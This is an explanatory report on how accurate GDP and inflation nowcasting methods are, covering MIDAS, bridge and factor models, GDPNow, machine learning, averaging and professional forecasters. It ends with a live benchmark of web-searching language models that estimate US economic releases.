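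| Assunção and Fernandes | Portugal, 2002–2019 (72 quarters) | Pseudo-real-time | Days 0, 30, 60, 90, 100 |
| Atlanta Fed, GDPNow | US, 2011:Q3–2025:Q2 (56 quarters) | Real-time | After major releases |
| Siliverstovs, New York Fed model | US, 2002:Q1–2020:Q2 (74 quarters) | Simulated to 2015, live from 2016 | 21 weekly dates |

Error sizes are not comparable across rows, because some studies measure quarterly growth, some annualised growth and one apparently growth over a year. Percentage changes within a row are safer to compare.

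### Monthly indicators of US growth

Coincident indicators move with the economy rather than ahead of it. Clements and Galvão tested three of them, one at a time, in MIDAS regressions. The RMSEs below are in percentage points of quarterly growth, so multiplying by four gives roughly the annualised error.

| Indicator | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | Change from k = 0 to k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.431 | 0.382 | 0.351 | −19% |
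| Capacity utilisation | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.435 | −5% |
| Employment | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.427 | −1% |

With two months of industrial production for the current quarter, the MIDAS regression's RMSE was nearly 20% lower than an autoregression's and 22% lower than that of a quarterly model that used production only up to the end of the previous quarter. With no months from the current quarter (k = 0), it was already 4% lower than the quarterly model's, so most of the 22% came from the two new months.

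With employment, the gain over the quarterly model was also statistically significant, but it was only 2%, or 0.01 points of quarterly growth, which is too small to matter in practice. With capacity utilisation, the gain was 1% and could be due to chance. Part of the contrast probably comes from how Clements and Galvão entered the series in the regressions. They measured employment growth over twelve months, so one new month changed the input very little, but they measured production growth over a single month.

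The production results roughly fit the theoretical weights in how the fall in mean squared error divides between the two months of data. The first month accounts for 64% of the total fall and the second for 36%, compared with the 69% and 31% implied by the weights on monthly growth.

However, measuring from k = 0 exaggerates the improvement. When the production data stopped one month earlier (h = 4/3), the RMSE was 0.393, lower than the 0.431 at k = 0. The test quarters are almost the same, so adding the last month of the previous quarter seems to have made the forecast worse, which would not happen with an ideal forecast. Estimating separately at each horizon may be the cause. Measured from 0.393, the later data cut the error by only 11%.

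The results for leading indicators were mixed:

| Leading indicator | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | Change from k = 0 to k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier delivery times | 0.490 | 0.434 | 0.422 | −14% |
| Stock prices | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.509 | −7% |
| Capital goods orders | 0.537 | 0.593 | 0.507 | −6% |
| Consumer expectations | 0.488 | 0.484 | 0.485 | −1% |
| Interest-rate spread | 0.594 | 0.596 | 0.594 | 0% |
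| Money supply | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.557 | +1% |
| Building permits | 0.419 | 0.426 | 0.424 | +1% |
| Unemployment claims | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.490 | +8% |
| Weekly hours | 0.529 | 0.593 | 0.620 | +17% |
| Consumer goods orders | 0.425 | 0.482 | 0.526 | +24% |

Errors fell for four indicators, rose for five and stayed the same for one. At k = 2, only delivery times, consumer expectations and building permits gave significantly smaller errors than the quarterly model. Permits had nearly the lowest error of the ten, but the new months of data did not reduce it. This makes sense because February's permits are for building work that will mostly take place after March.

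That reasoning explains why new months may not help, but not why errors rose by up to 24%, since the regression could have given the newest months no weight. A rise that large suggests that the weights were poorly estimated or that the relationship with GDP had changed since the estimation period. With 51 forecasts, a few quarters with large errors could also produce it.

In these tests, the nowcast for each quarter is a single number. McAlinn (2018), in *Dynamic Mixed Frequency Synthesis for Economic Nowcasting*, nowcasts US growth from several monthly series and finds that data from within the quarter markedly improve both the point estimate and the predicted probability distribution.

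### Inflation behaves differently

Clements and Galvão also forecast inflation in the GDP deflator, the price index that statisticians use to separate real growth from price changes. They again made 77 real-time forecasts for each horizon, but the horizons were all whole quarters, from four quarters ahead to one. The indicators were unemployment, capacity utilisation and the money supply. All the regressions included past inflation.

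| Quarters ahead | RMSE with unemployment | Against an autoregression: unemployment | Capacity utilisation | Money supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.308 | −4.9% | −5.0% | −3.6% |
| 3 | 0.309 | −1.4% | −0.8% | +1.2% |
| 2 | 0.316 | −0.5% | 0.0% | +0.4% |
| 1 | 0.275 | −0.5% | +0.1% | −3.0% |

Forecasts of GDP growth using industrial production were about 10% more accurate than an autoregression when the data stopped four months before the end of the target quarter, and nearly 20% more accurate when they stopped one month before it. For inflation, unemployment and capacity utilisation improved forecasts most a year ahead and hardly at all one quarter ahead. Inflation is more persistent than growth, so last quarter's figure already predicts the next one well and other indicators add less.

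The money supply was the exception, with a significant 3% gain one quarter ahead. A model using quarterly averages of the money supply did slightly better, so the monthly timing of the data did not contribute to that gain.

This is a weak test of inflation nowcasting in practice, because none of the three indicators is a price. Someone nowcasting the deflator today would start with monthly consumer prices, which measure much of the same thing. The results show that timely activity data are of limited use for inflation at short horizons, but they do not show how fast errors fall as price data arrive.

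### Two months of daily financial prices

Andreou and colleagues compared forecasts made with and without two months of daily financial prices from the current quarter. Their regressions also contained past GDP growth and factors from quarterly macroeconomic data, which they did not update within the quarter, so any gain in accuracy comes from the prices alone.

The table gives the RMSE as a share of the error of a random walk, the simplest benchmark in the study. In each cell, the first figure is for forecasts without the two months of prices, and the second is for forecasts with them. Each forecast combines many regressions, one for each financial series.

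| Financial series | 2006–2008 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 0.70 |
| Corporate risk (such as credit spreads) | 0.63 → 0.43 | 0.69 → 0.64 |
| Government securities | 0.60 → 0.46 | 0.80 → 0.70 |
| Equities | 0.58 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 0.69 |
| Exchange rates | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.83 → 0.82 |
| Commodities | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.79 → 0.79 |

The error for all series together fell from about 1.9 to 1.6 annualised points in the short period (2006–2008) and from about 1.9 to 1.8 in the longer one (2001–2008). The short period had 93 series and the longer one 65, but that does not explain the difference, because with the same 65 series the error fell by 14% in the short period and by 4% in the longer one.

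The years tested probably matter more. The short test covers at most twelve quarters, including the one in which Lehman Brothers collapsed. All the models did worse in the last quarter of 2008, but those with two months of current prices worsened least. Measures of corporate risk also improved most in that test, as one would expect in a credit crisis. It is much less certain how much these prices would help in another kind of downturn or in ordinary years.

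The design also tends to lower the errors. For each series, Andreou and colleagues kept the lag structure that had worked best in the test quarters, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. This affects the forecasts both with and without current prices, so it casts more doubt on the size of the errors than on the difference between them.

### From day 0 to day 100 in Portugal

Assunção and Fernandes used six bridge equations with different mixes of surveys, production, sales, card payments and trade, and took the median of their forecasts. They also tried a version that includes forecasts adjusted for each equation's last error. The errors are in percentage points. The Theta method in the last row extrapolates GDP from its own past and uses no monthly data.

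| | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, six equations | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| RMSE, six equations | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| MAE with error adjustment | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| MAE, Theta method | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The MAE of the six equations fell by 26% over the hundred days. The largest drop, from 0.50 to 0.45, came between days 30 and 60, when the previous quarter's GDP also came out. The error of the Theta method, which used no surveys, sales or production data, also fell by 0.05 points over the same period. The GDP release could therefore account for the whole drop, and the remaining 0.09 points of the total fall are a better estimate of what the monthly data contributed.

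The target appears to be growth over the same quarter of the previous year, which makes the previous quarter's figure especially valuable. Growth over a year combines four quarterly growth rates, of which the forecaster knew two at day 30 and three at day 60. The release of the previous quarter's figure would probably have a smaller effect in a study of quarter-on-quarter growth.

Errors were also much larger in some years than in others. With the error adjustment, the MAE for 2002–2015 was 0.59 at day 0 and 0.42 at day 100. Combined with the full-period figures, this implies errors of only about 0.2 points in the calm years of 2016–2019, even at day 0. Data released after day 0 therefore reduced the average error by 0.17 points in 2002–2015, but probably by less than 0.1 in 2016–2019.

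### What each group of releases adds

A forecast made on a fixed date reflects many data releases at once. To separate their effects, Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008), in *Nowcasting*, sorted 35 monthly US releases, containing about 200 series, into 15 groups and updated a factor model after each group. The test covers the 40 quarters from 1995 to 2004 and is pseudo-real-time, meaning that it follows the order of the releases but uses data collected in March 2005 instead of the figures available at the time.

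| Point in the quarter | Release | Effect on the nowcast's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the first month | Industrial production for the previous month | Error rises |
| Third week of the first month | Philadelphia Fed business survey, with housing construction | Large fall |
| Start of the second month | Employment report for the first month | Large fall |
| Middle of the second month | Industrial production for the first month | No clear further fall |

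During the first month of the quarter, the model was less accurate than a forecast of constant growth. It became the more accurate of the two when the employment report came out at the start of the second month, and its error then declined as more data arrived. Just after that report, its mean squared error for the current quarter was 9% lower than the constant-growth forecast's. In forecasts made on the same date, its error was 5% higher than the constant-growth forecast's for the next quarter and 18% higher for four quarters ahead.

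Giannone and colleagues attribute the fall in the third week to the Philadelphia survey. This is plausible because the survey provides the first data on the current month, while the two housing series in the same group describe the previous month. However, the test did not separate the survey's effect from that of the housing series. The study also understates the value of financial prices, since it treats them as monthly averages that become available only at the end of the month.

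### Surveys and hard data: content or timing?

The Philadelphia survey reduced the error a great deal and industrial production hardly at all. As in the earlier factor-model example, the order of publication affects how much credit each release gets, so this difference does not by itself show that surveys are the better guide to GDP. Giannone and colleagues give the extreme case in which two groups of data contain exactly the same information and the one published first gets all the credit.

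The order of release strongly affects how much each indicator reduces the uncertainty, even when the indicators differ in quality. Suppose the uncertainty about October's factor has a variance of 1. A survey measures the factor with a noise variance of 1, and a hard indicator, which is twice as precise, has a noise variance of 0.5. Together they reduce the variance to 0.25, whichever is released first.

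| Order of release | Variance after the first release | Variance after both | Survey's share of the reduction | Hard indicator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey first | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67% | 33% |
| Hard indicator first | 0.33 | 0.25 | 11% | 89% |

The less precise indicator gets two-thirds of the credit for the gain in accuracy if it comes out first and about a tenth if it comes out second. Ranking indicators by release effect is therefore mainly useful for deciding which publication dates to watch.

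To compare the content of both indicators, a forecaster has to use the same number of months of data for each. Clements and Galvão's results allow a rough comparison because they tested each indicator separately at each offset. With two months of data, the RMSE was 0.351 for industrial production, 0.422 for supplier delivery times (from a survey of purchasing managers) and 0.485 for consumer expectations. The production test covers different years from the survey test, but the two periods were about equally hard to forecast. The autoregression's error was about 0.42 in the survey test and a little over 0.43 in the production test.

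Production also gives more accurate forecasts at the same calendar date. On 1 March a forecaster has delivery times for January and February but production only for January. The errors were 0.422 with delivery times and 0.382 with production. Production was more than 10% better than the autoregression, while delivery times were no better. However, delivery times are only one question in the purchasing managers' survey, and a broader index might do better.

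Employment figures are hard data by the definition used here, but they usually come out in the first week of the following month, so they don't fit a simple division into early surveys and late hard data. Giannone and colleagues found that the employment report had a large effect, while Clements and Galvão found almost no effect from new months of employment data. Giannone and colleagues used a whole group of labour and wage series and measured the value it added to earlier releases. Clements and Galvão used a single series, twelve-month employment growth, and measured its value alone.

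Surveys seem to matter most early in the quarter, mainly because they are released before hard data. This agrees with O'Keeffe and Petrova's factor model, in which the weights on surveys fall towards zero as hard data arrive. The evidence that hard data contain more information is less direct. A cleaner test would be to run one factor model twice over the same quarters, first with the actual release calendar and then with every series ending in the same month. If the surveys lost their influence in the second run, timing would explain their influence in the first.

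### GDPNow's record

The Atlanta Fed compares GDPNow's final estimate for each quarter with BEA's first figure. Over the 56 quarters from 2011:Q3 to 2025:Q2, the mean absolute error was 0.77 percentage points of annualised growth and the root mean squared error (RMSE) was 1.17. Estimates for quarters before 2014:Q2 come from versions of the model that predate its public launch. A back-test on revised data for 2000–2013, using the data coverage available just before each release, gave an RMSE of 1.15.

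The RMSE is about 1.5 times the MAE. For normally distributed errors the ratio would be about 1.25, so a few very large misses, most of them from the pandemic, must be raising the RMSE. Higgins and McTier, in *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic*, report an MAE of about 0.5 points for the five and a half years before the pandemic and 1.9 points from its start until the first quarter of 2022.

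If the second figure covers the nine quarters from 2020:Q1 to 2022:Q1, those quarters account for about 40% of the total absolute error in the 56-quarter record. The other 47 quarters had an average absolute error of about 0.55, which is a better guide to an ordinary quarter than 0.77, although nobody knows in advance whether the next quarter will be ordinary.

The choice between GDPNow's versions with and without gold for 2025:Q1 changes the 56-quarter MAE by only 0.02 points and the RMSE by about 0.03.

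GDPNow generally becomes more accurate as the release date approaches. Higgins and McTier tracked the errors in its component forecasts from the first estimate, about 90 days before the release, through the monthly ISM surveys and the income and spending reports to the final estimate. Most components improved over the quarter, both before and during the pandemic. The main exception was government spending. During the pandemic, its forecasts stopped improving as the quarter went on, and just before the release they were nearly as large a source of error as the forecasts of spending on services.

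In the five quarters from 2021:Q1 to 2022:Q1, the version of the Atlanta Fed's model then in use became less accurate after the ISM surveys for the first and second months. The extreme values of 2020 had distorted some of the equations that fill in missing months, especially for state and local government. An adjusted version, which the Atlanta Fed adopted in 2022, did not lose accuracy after those surveys. Once the second income and spending report was out, the two versions gave similar nowcasts, because actual figures had replaced many of the filled-in ones.

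The adjusted version had the benefit of hindsight, so its better results for those quarters are unsurprising. The comparison is still useful because both versions received the same surveys on the same dates. When a release seems to contain bad information, the fault may be in the equation that uses it.

According to Higgins and McTier, GDPNow's final estimates for the second and fourth quarters of 2021 were accurate largely because errors in the components happened to offset each other. The errors did not offset in the first quarter of 2022, when GDPNow's final estimate of GDP growth was 0.4% and BEA's first figure was −1.4%. Most of the error was in net exports. For sales to private domestic buyers, which exclude trade, inventories and government, the error was only 0.3 percentage points.

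### Expansions and recessions

Siliverstovs compared the New York Fed model's advantage in expansions and recessions. In expansions, even at its best, the model was only about as accurate as the historical mean of GDP growth. In recessions, its mean squared error was about 90% lower than the historical mean's, which corresponds to an RMSE about 68% lower (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

The historical mean is a poor forecast in a recession, because it keeps predicting normal growth while output falls. In an expansion, growth stays fairly close to its average, and much of its quarterly movement is hard to predict even with monthly data. The nowcasts' relative gain was large in recessions, but they may still have been less accurate then than in expansions. In the earlier work that Siliverstovs reviews, forecast errors were generally larger in recessions.

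An example shows how this affects an average. The period 2002–2019 has 65 quarters of expansion and 7 of recession by Siliverstovs's dates. The historical mean's RMSEs in the first two rows are invented. The nowcast's RMSEs in those rows are calculated from them, using equal accuracy in expansions and a 90% lower squared error in recessions.

| | Quarters | Historical mean, RMSE | Nowcast, RMSE |
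|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 65 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recession | 7 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| All | 72 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Over the whole period, the nowcast's RMSE is 29% lower than the mean's, although the nowcast is no better than the mean in nine quarters out of ten. The 29% figure therefore overstates the nowcast's advantage in expansions and understates it in recessions. It also depends on how many recession quarters the test includes, and would be zero if there were none.

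Siliverstovs found the same pattern in another mixed-frequency model, which Carriero and colleagues had tested on US growth from 1985 to 2011. The model's RMSE was up to 22% lower than an autoregression's over the full period. Most of that gain came from a few recession quarters, when the reduction reached almost 60%, while in expansions the two models were about equally accurate. Siliverstovs and Wochner later extended the comparison to more than 200 US series and again found that the gains were concentrated around turning points.

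The large improvement from financial prices in 2006–2008 may also come mostly from the recession, and the Portuguese errors fell most in the years that included the financial and debt crises. Recessions are less likely to explain Clements and Galvão's gain from industrial production, since their test period contains only the fairly mild ones of 1990–91 and 2001. But they did not report expansions separately, so those few recession quarters could still account for part of the gain.

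Turning points are also when a nowcast moves most within the quarter. The New York Fed model's estimate for 2009:Q3, the first quarter after the recession, rose from −1.76% on 29 May to 5.1% on 30 October. A forecaster who relied on the historical mean would have missed the fall in output during the recession. But nobody could have used the mean in expansions and switched to the nowcast in recessions, because economists date a recession only after it has begun, and often after it has ended.

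## How the methods, professional forecasters and AI systems compare

Which nowcasting method is most accurate depends on the forecast date. For example, the accuracy ranking of GDPNow and the component-based factor model of O’Keeffe and Petrova reverses about six weeks before the official release. Rankings also differ between countries and between calm years and crises, so any claim that one method is more accurate than another should include the forecast date and test period.

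### Rankings within the quarter

O'Keeffe and Petrova compared their model with the New York Fed's standard factor model weekly, from four weeks before the quarter began until BEA's first estimate. Their model had a smaller RMSE at every point over 2006–2024, by about 15% on average. They left 2009:Q1, 2020:Q2 and 2020:Q3 out of the averages, so the gain applies to quarters without extreme swings.

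The standard model also tended to overestimate growth, while the new one did not, so part of the 15% may come from removing a steady bias. A forecaster could try the same correction without a new model by subtracting the standard model's average past error from its forecasts.

Over 51 quarters between 2011 and 2024, the component-based model was more accurate than GDPNow until about six weeks before the release, and GDPNow was more accurate after that. For 2026:Q4, the switch would fall around 17 December. By then, retail sales data would be available through November (k = 2), but consumer spending and trade data only through October (k = 1).

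This timing fits Higgins's view that building GDP from its components becomes more useful near the release. The comparison may understate GDPNow's accuracy because it measures errors against GDP data as of April 2025, whereas GDPNow forecasts BEA's first estimate.

Kuzin and colleagues found a similar split between two other methods for euro-area GDP. MIDAS regressions that included past growth did well at short horizons and mixed-frequency VARs did well at long ones, according to the summary in *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025). A plausible reason is that the newest months matter most at short horizons, and MIDAS estimates their weights directly. At long horizons most of the months are missing, and a VAR forecasts them jointly.

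### Factor models across countries

A forecaster with dozens of indicators can either summarise them in a few factors before forecasting, or make one forecast per indicator and average the results. Jansen, Jin and de Winter (2012), in *Forecasting and nowcasting real GDP*, compared these strategies for the euro area and its five largest economies over 1996–2011. Five of their eleven models used factors. The other six, including bridge equations, MIDAS regressions and VARs, averaged forecasts from single indicators.

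The dynamic factor model and a simpler static one did best, especially during the financial crisis. The static model is an ordinary quarterly regression on factors, without a Kalman filter to predict missing values. Its success suggests that much of the gain came from summarising the indicators in factors rather than from the dynamic model's more elaborate treatment of time.

This does not contradict Clements and Galvão's result in favour of averaging, because their alternative was one large MIDAS equation, not a factor model.

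Other institutions rank the methods differently. MIDAS did best for British GDP among the Bank of England's models, according to results collected by Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn. For world GDP, the Bank's economists found MIDAS better in normal times and a factor model better in crises. A 2015 review at the European Central Bank reached the opposite view on crises, finding factor models more vulnerable than bridge equations to structural change. This may be because factor models forecast better when many indicators fall together in their usual proportions, and worse when those proportions change.

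### Machine learning against traditional models

Machine-learning methods choose indicators automatically, and many can also capture curved relationships and interactions. GDP is difficult for them because there is little data. More than half of all countries have fewer than 100 GDP observations, and none has many more than 300.

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, writing for the International Monetary Fund, tested seven traditional models and eleven machine-learning algorithms. Two of the algorithms are linear: the LASSO, described in the section on MIDAS regressions, and Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients. The rest include random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks.

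They first created artificial economies with 120 monthly indicators and repeated each experiment 500 times. In the linear version, GDP growth was a weighted sum of hidden monthly series. In the most complicated version, it also depended on squares and products of those series. The table shows each model's RMSE divided by the RMSE of an autoregression, for samples of 40, 100 and 200 quarters. They estimated the models on 70% of each sample and tested them on the rest.

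| Method | Linear: 40 | 100 | 200 | With interactions: 40 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pass regression filter | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Elastic Net | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| LASSO | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Bridge equation | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
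| Dynamic factor model | 1.22 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Neural network | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The three-pass regression filter, a factor method that gives more weight to indicators closely related to GDP, performed best in most cases. Elastic Net performed better in the simulated linear economy once the sample exceeded 100 quarters. The simulation suits the filter because a few common factors generate both the indicators and GDP.

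Longer samples helped the linear algorithms most and did not help the neural network. With 200 quarters of data, interactions made every method in the table except the neural network at least 19% less accurate relative to the autoregression. Interactions also gave random forests no advantage over Elastic Net. Even 200 quarters, or 50 years, seem too few to learn interactions from noisy indicators.

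The second part of the study used real data from six countries and tested nowcasts from 2018 to early 2024. The next table gives the errors as RMSEs in percentage points of growth. The study reports them only to the nearest percentage point, so small differences do not show. The third column gives the number of complete quarters available before the test, calculated from the sample dates.

| Country | Monthly indicators | Quarters before the test | ARIMA benchmark | Bridge | Dynamic factor | Elastic Net | Random forest |
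|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 90 | 50 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| France | 77 | 71 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| India | 15 | 67 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Mauritius | 13 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Türkiye | 55 | 51 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Vietnam | 26 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The benchmark, ARIMA, predicts GDP only from its own past values. Traditional models performed best in four countries (the dynamic factor model in China and India, and the bridge equation in France and Vietnam). A linear machine-learning method performed best in Türkiye and Mauritius. No nonlinear algorithm performed best in any country.

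All these nowcasts are made as of the end of the quarter and assume complete data for every indicator, so the ranking applies only to k = 3 and could be quite different at k = 1. At k = 3, a bridge equation has no missing months to forecast, and a dynamic factor model gains nothing from its ability to handle a ragged edge.

The choice of indicators may also have favoured the traditional models. In the simulation, an automatic procedure chose the bridge equation's indicators, and LASSO and Elastic Net beat the bridge equation at every sample length. In the country tests, the researchers chose the traditional models' indicators themselves, partly by adding and removing series to find the lowest RMSE. If they measured that RMSE in the test quarters, the traditional models had the benefit of hindsight. The machine-learning methods had a smaller advantage of the same kind, because the study tried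 two ways of converting their monthly data and reports the better result.

### Why other studies favour flexible methods

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn cite several studies that found the opposite. Richardson and colleagues found machine learning more accurate than a dynamic factor model for New Zealand. Kant and colleagues favoured random forests for Dutch GDP, and Soybilgen and Yazgan found that tree-based methods worked well for the United States. Zhang and colleagues preferred linear machine-learning methods for China.

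Sample length explains some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. It helps explain the poor results in Mauritius, where the first models had about 15 quarters of data. But the random forest did badly in India with 67 quarters, while other studies got good results with it in countries whose GDP series are not much longer.

The test period matters at least as much. Nearly half of the IMF study's test quarters fall in 2020–2022, and Elastic Net came first for Türkiye in that test. When the researchers tested Türkiye over the calmer years 2012–2017, the top three were the bridge equation, the random forest and the dynamic factor model. Bolhuis and Rayner had also favoured the random forest for Türkiye in an earlier study.

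The study's separate pandemic results are hard to rely on. In Mauritius, the ARIMA benchmark's reported RMSE is about 1 point for 2020–2022 and 8 points for the whole test period. This would make the benchmark far more accurate during the pandemic than outside it, which is implausible. The finding that no model beat the benchmark in India, Mauritius or Vietnam during the pandemic is therefore weak evidence against the models.

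The result can also depend on which methods are compared. In the linear simulation with 40 quarters, the random forest's RMSE was 25% lower than the dynamic factor model's, but the three-pass filter's was a third lower than the random forest's. Comparing only the random forest and the dynamic factor model would therefore make machine learning look like the most accurate approach.

The IMF study did not cover Bayesian neural networks, a flexible method that Hauzenberger and colleagues developed for the short samples typical of macroeconomics. The evidence against neural networks trained in the standard way does not show how well Bayesian ones would do.

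### When averaging helps

Instead of choosing one method, a forecaster can average several. If two nowcasts have the same RMSE and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

RMSE of the average = RMSE of either one × √[(1 + ρ) ÷ 2]

The average of two nowcasts can also be more accurate than the better one, provided the other is not too much worse. The table shows both effects for equal weights.

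| Correlation of errors | Gain when both are equally accurate | Averaging beats the better one if the other's RMSE is larger by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 5% |

Nowcasts made on the same day from the same indicators tend to miss in the same direction, so the last row of the table is often the realistic case. Averaging two similar factor models then improves accuracy only slightly. A factor model and a component model differ more, and in early 2025 they missed in opposite directions.

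The IMF results show that including a weak method can make an average less accurate than its best member. For India, the LASSO had an RMSE of about 4 points, a single decision tree about 7, and their average 5. On these rounded figures the tree's error was 75% larger, so an equally weighted average would not have beaten the LASSO even if the two methods' errors had been unrelated. None of the study's four combinations beat the best single models, but all four mixed the LASSO with nonlinear algorithms. The study did not test an average of its strongest methods, such as a bridge equation, a dynamic factor model and Elastic Net.

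Averaging is also insurance against choosing the wrong model, as Schumacher's steadier results from many bridge equations suggested.

### Professional forecasters and judgement

Published consensus forecasts are averages too, but they also draw on judgement. In a European Central Bank survey, the bank's panel of forecasters described 40% of their short-term GDP forecasts as based on judgement. Jansen and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts often contained information that the best statistical model had missed. A consensus can therefore improve a model's nowcast even when the consensus is less accurate than the model.

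In the United States, O'Keeffe and Petrova found that their model was about as accurate as the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Blue Chip consensus on comparable dates. At the end of the quarter, the Blue Chip consensus was closer to the GDP figures as of April 2025 than BEA's advance estimates were. This is possible because forecasters do not necessarily reproduce the errors in the advance estimates.

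Van Rooijen, van Dijk and de Winter (2025), in *Designing a Nowcasting Model for GDP Growth*, tried 360 versions of a dynamic factor model on Dutch data for 2013–2023. The best version used several factors, few lags and a medium-sized dataset of 67 monthly series that included surveys. Using 129 monthly series did not improve on it.

In normal times this model beat the professional forecasts that Consensus Economics collects. During the pandemic the professionals were much more accurate than the statistical models. They could read about a lockdown on the day the government announced it and estimate which businesses would close. A factor model could not reflect the lockdown until monthly data came out, and its historical data contained nothing similar.

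Van Rooijen and colleagues selected their best model using errors from the test period, and the test was pseudo-real-time, so their results may overstate the model's advantage in normal times. The finding that the model lost during the pandemic is more secure, because the same hindsight should have helped it then too.

Jansen and colleagues compared statistical models only with each other, so their finding that factor models were strongest in the 2008 financial crisis does not necessarily conflict with the Dutch result. The 2008 recession also spread over several quarters and appeared in surveys, orders and production as it developed. Judgement is probably most valuable when a shock is sudden and its cause is visible before the data arrive.

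### Language models with web search

A large language model can also read the news and official reports and produce a new estimate at any time. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* describes a live test called LiveMacroEval. Researchers gave four language models web search and asked them every hour to estimate 16 US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices and retail sales. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The main test covered figures published between December 2025 and early May 2026, and the latest results run to August 2026.

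When a language model is asked to nowcast GDP for 2019, its training data may already include the official figure, and instructing it to ignore later knowledge only partly works. LiveMacroEval avoids this problem by collecting estimates live, before the official figure exists. After publication, GPT-5's estimates moved to the official value within a day, which shows that a test on past quarters could easily measure retrieval instead of forecasting.

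The language models were, however, instructed to look for expert consensus forecasts and other published trackers. The researchers found no sign of direct copying. For instance, daily changes in GPT-5's GDP estimate had a correlation of only −0.03 with those in GDPNow's. But the models could still learn from other nowcasts, whereas GDPNow uses only economic data.

### What the aggregate score measures

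The main benchmark was the Bloomberg consensus, the median of forecasts that economists submit before each release. To combine 16 indicators with different units, the researchers used the stock market:

1. Take the difference between a model's last estimate and the consensus, and divide it by the usual size of surprises in that indicator.
2. Multiply by the average reaction of US stock futures to such a surprise in 2010–2025. This gives a predicted price change.
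3. Compare it with the actual change from 5 minutes before the release to 30 minutes after.
4. Add up the squared errors over all releases, and do the same for the consensus, which by definition predicts no change.

score = (consensus errors − model errors) ÷ (consensus errors + model errors)

A score of 0 means a tie with the consensus. If futures rise by 0.10% after a release and the language model's estimate implied a rise of 0.04%, the squared errors of the consensus and the model are in the ratio 100 to 36, so the score is (100 − 36) ÷ (100 + 36) = 0.47. If the estimate had implied a fall of 0.04%, the ratio would be 100 to 196 and the score −0.32.

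| Forecaster | Score, last estimate before release |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 |
| ARIMA benchmark | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 |

GPT-5 matched the consensus, because its lead of 0.004 is well within the margin of error. The ranking again depends on the forecast date. When the researchers used each model's median estimate from the day before the release, Qwen3-235B led the language models at −0.007, while GPT-5 fell to −0.017 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to −0.132.

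Stock prices also move for reasons unrelated to the surprise, which limits how high anyone can score. If surprises explained a fifth of the variation in these price changes, a forecaster who knew every figure in advance would score only 0.11. The score also depends little on GDP, which has 8% of the total weight, compared with 61% for consumer prices and the ISM manufacturing survey together.

### GDP results and ordinary errors

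The paper names only two GDP releases in the main test. For 2025:Q4, BEA's first figure was 1.4%. The consensus was 2.8%, an error of 1.4 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's last estimate was 4.24%, an error of 2.8 points. For 2026:Q1, the official figure was 2.0%, and GPT-5's estimates shortly before the release were between 2.1% and 2.3%. In the error curves for that quarter, the consensus was accurate from the start and no language model clearly improved on it.

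The researchers also simulated bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on ranges for the official figure. Three of the four language models earned more than GDPNow on growth in 2026:Q1, while the New York Fed's nowcast earned the most. These results are limited evidence because all the bets concerned the same GDP figure, even though GPT-5 placed 1,423 hourly bets in the March window alone. Profits also depended on the price of each bet, so an early correct guess earned much more than a late one.

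Monthly indicators provide more outcomes for assessing forecast errors. The next table shows three cases that the researchers selected because an indicator changed direction sharply. All figures are monthly percentage changes.

| | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Bloomberg consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
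| GPT-5 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.6 |

All four language models missed in the same direction each time, so averaging them would not have removed the error. They seem to have relied too much on the recent trend. But near the release, all four had smaller errors than the consensus for payroll employment, producer prices and the ISM services survey.

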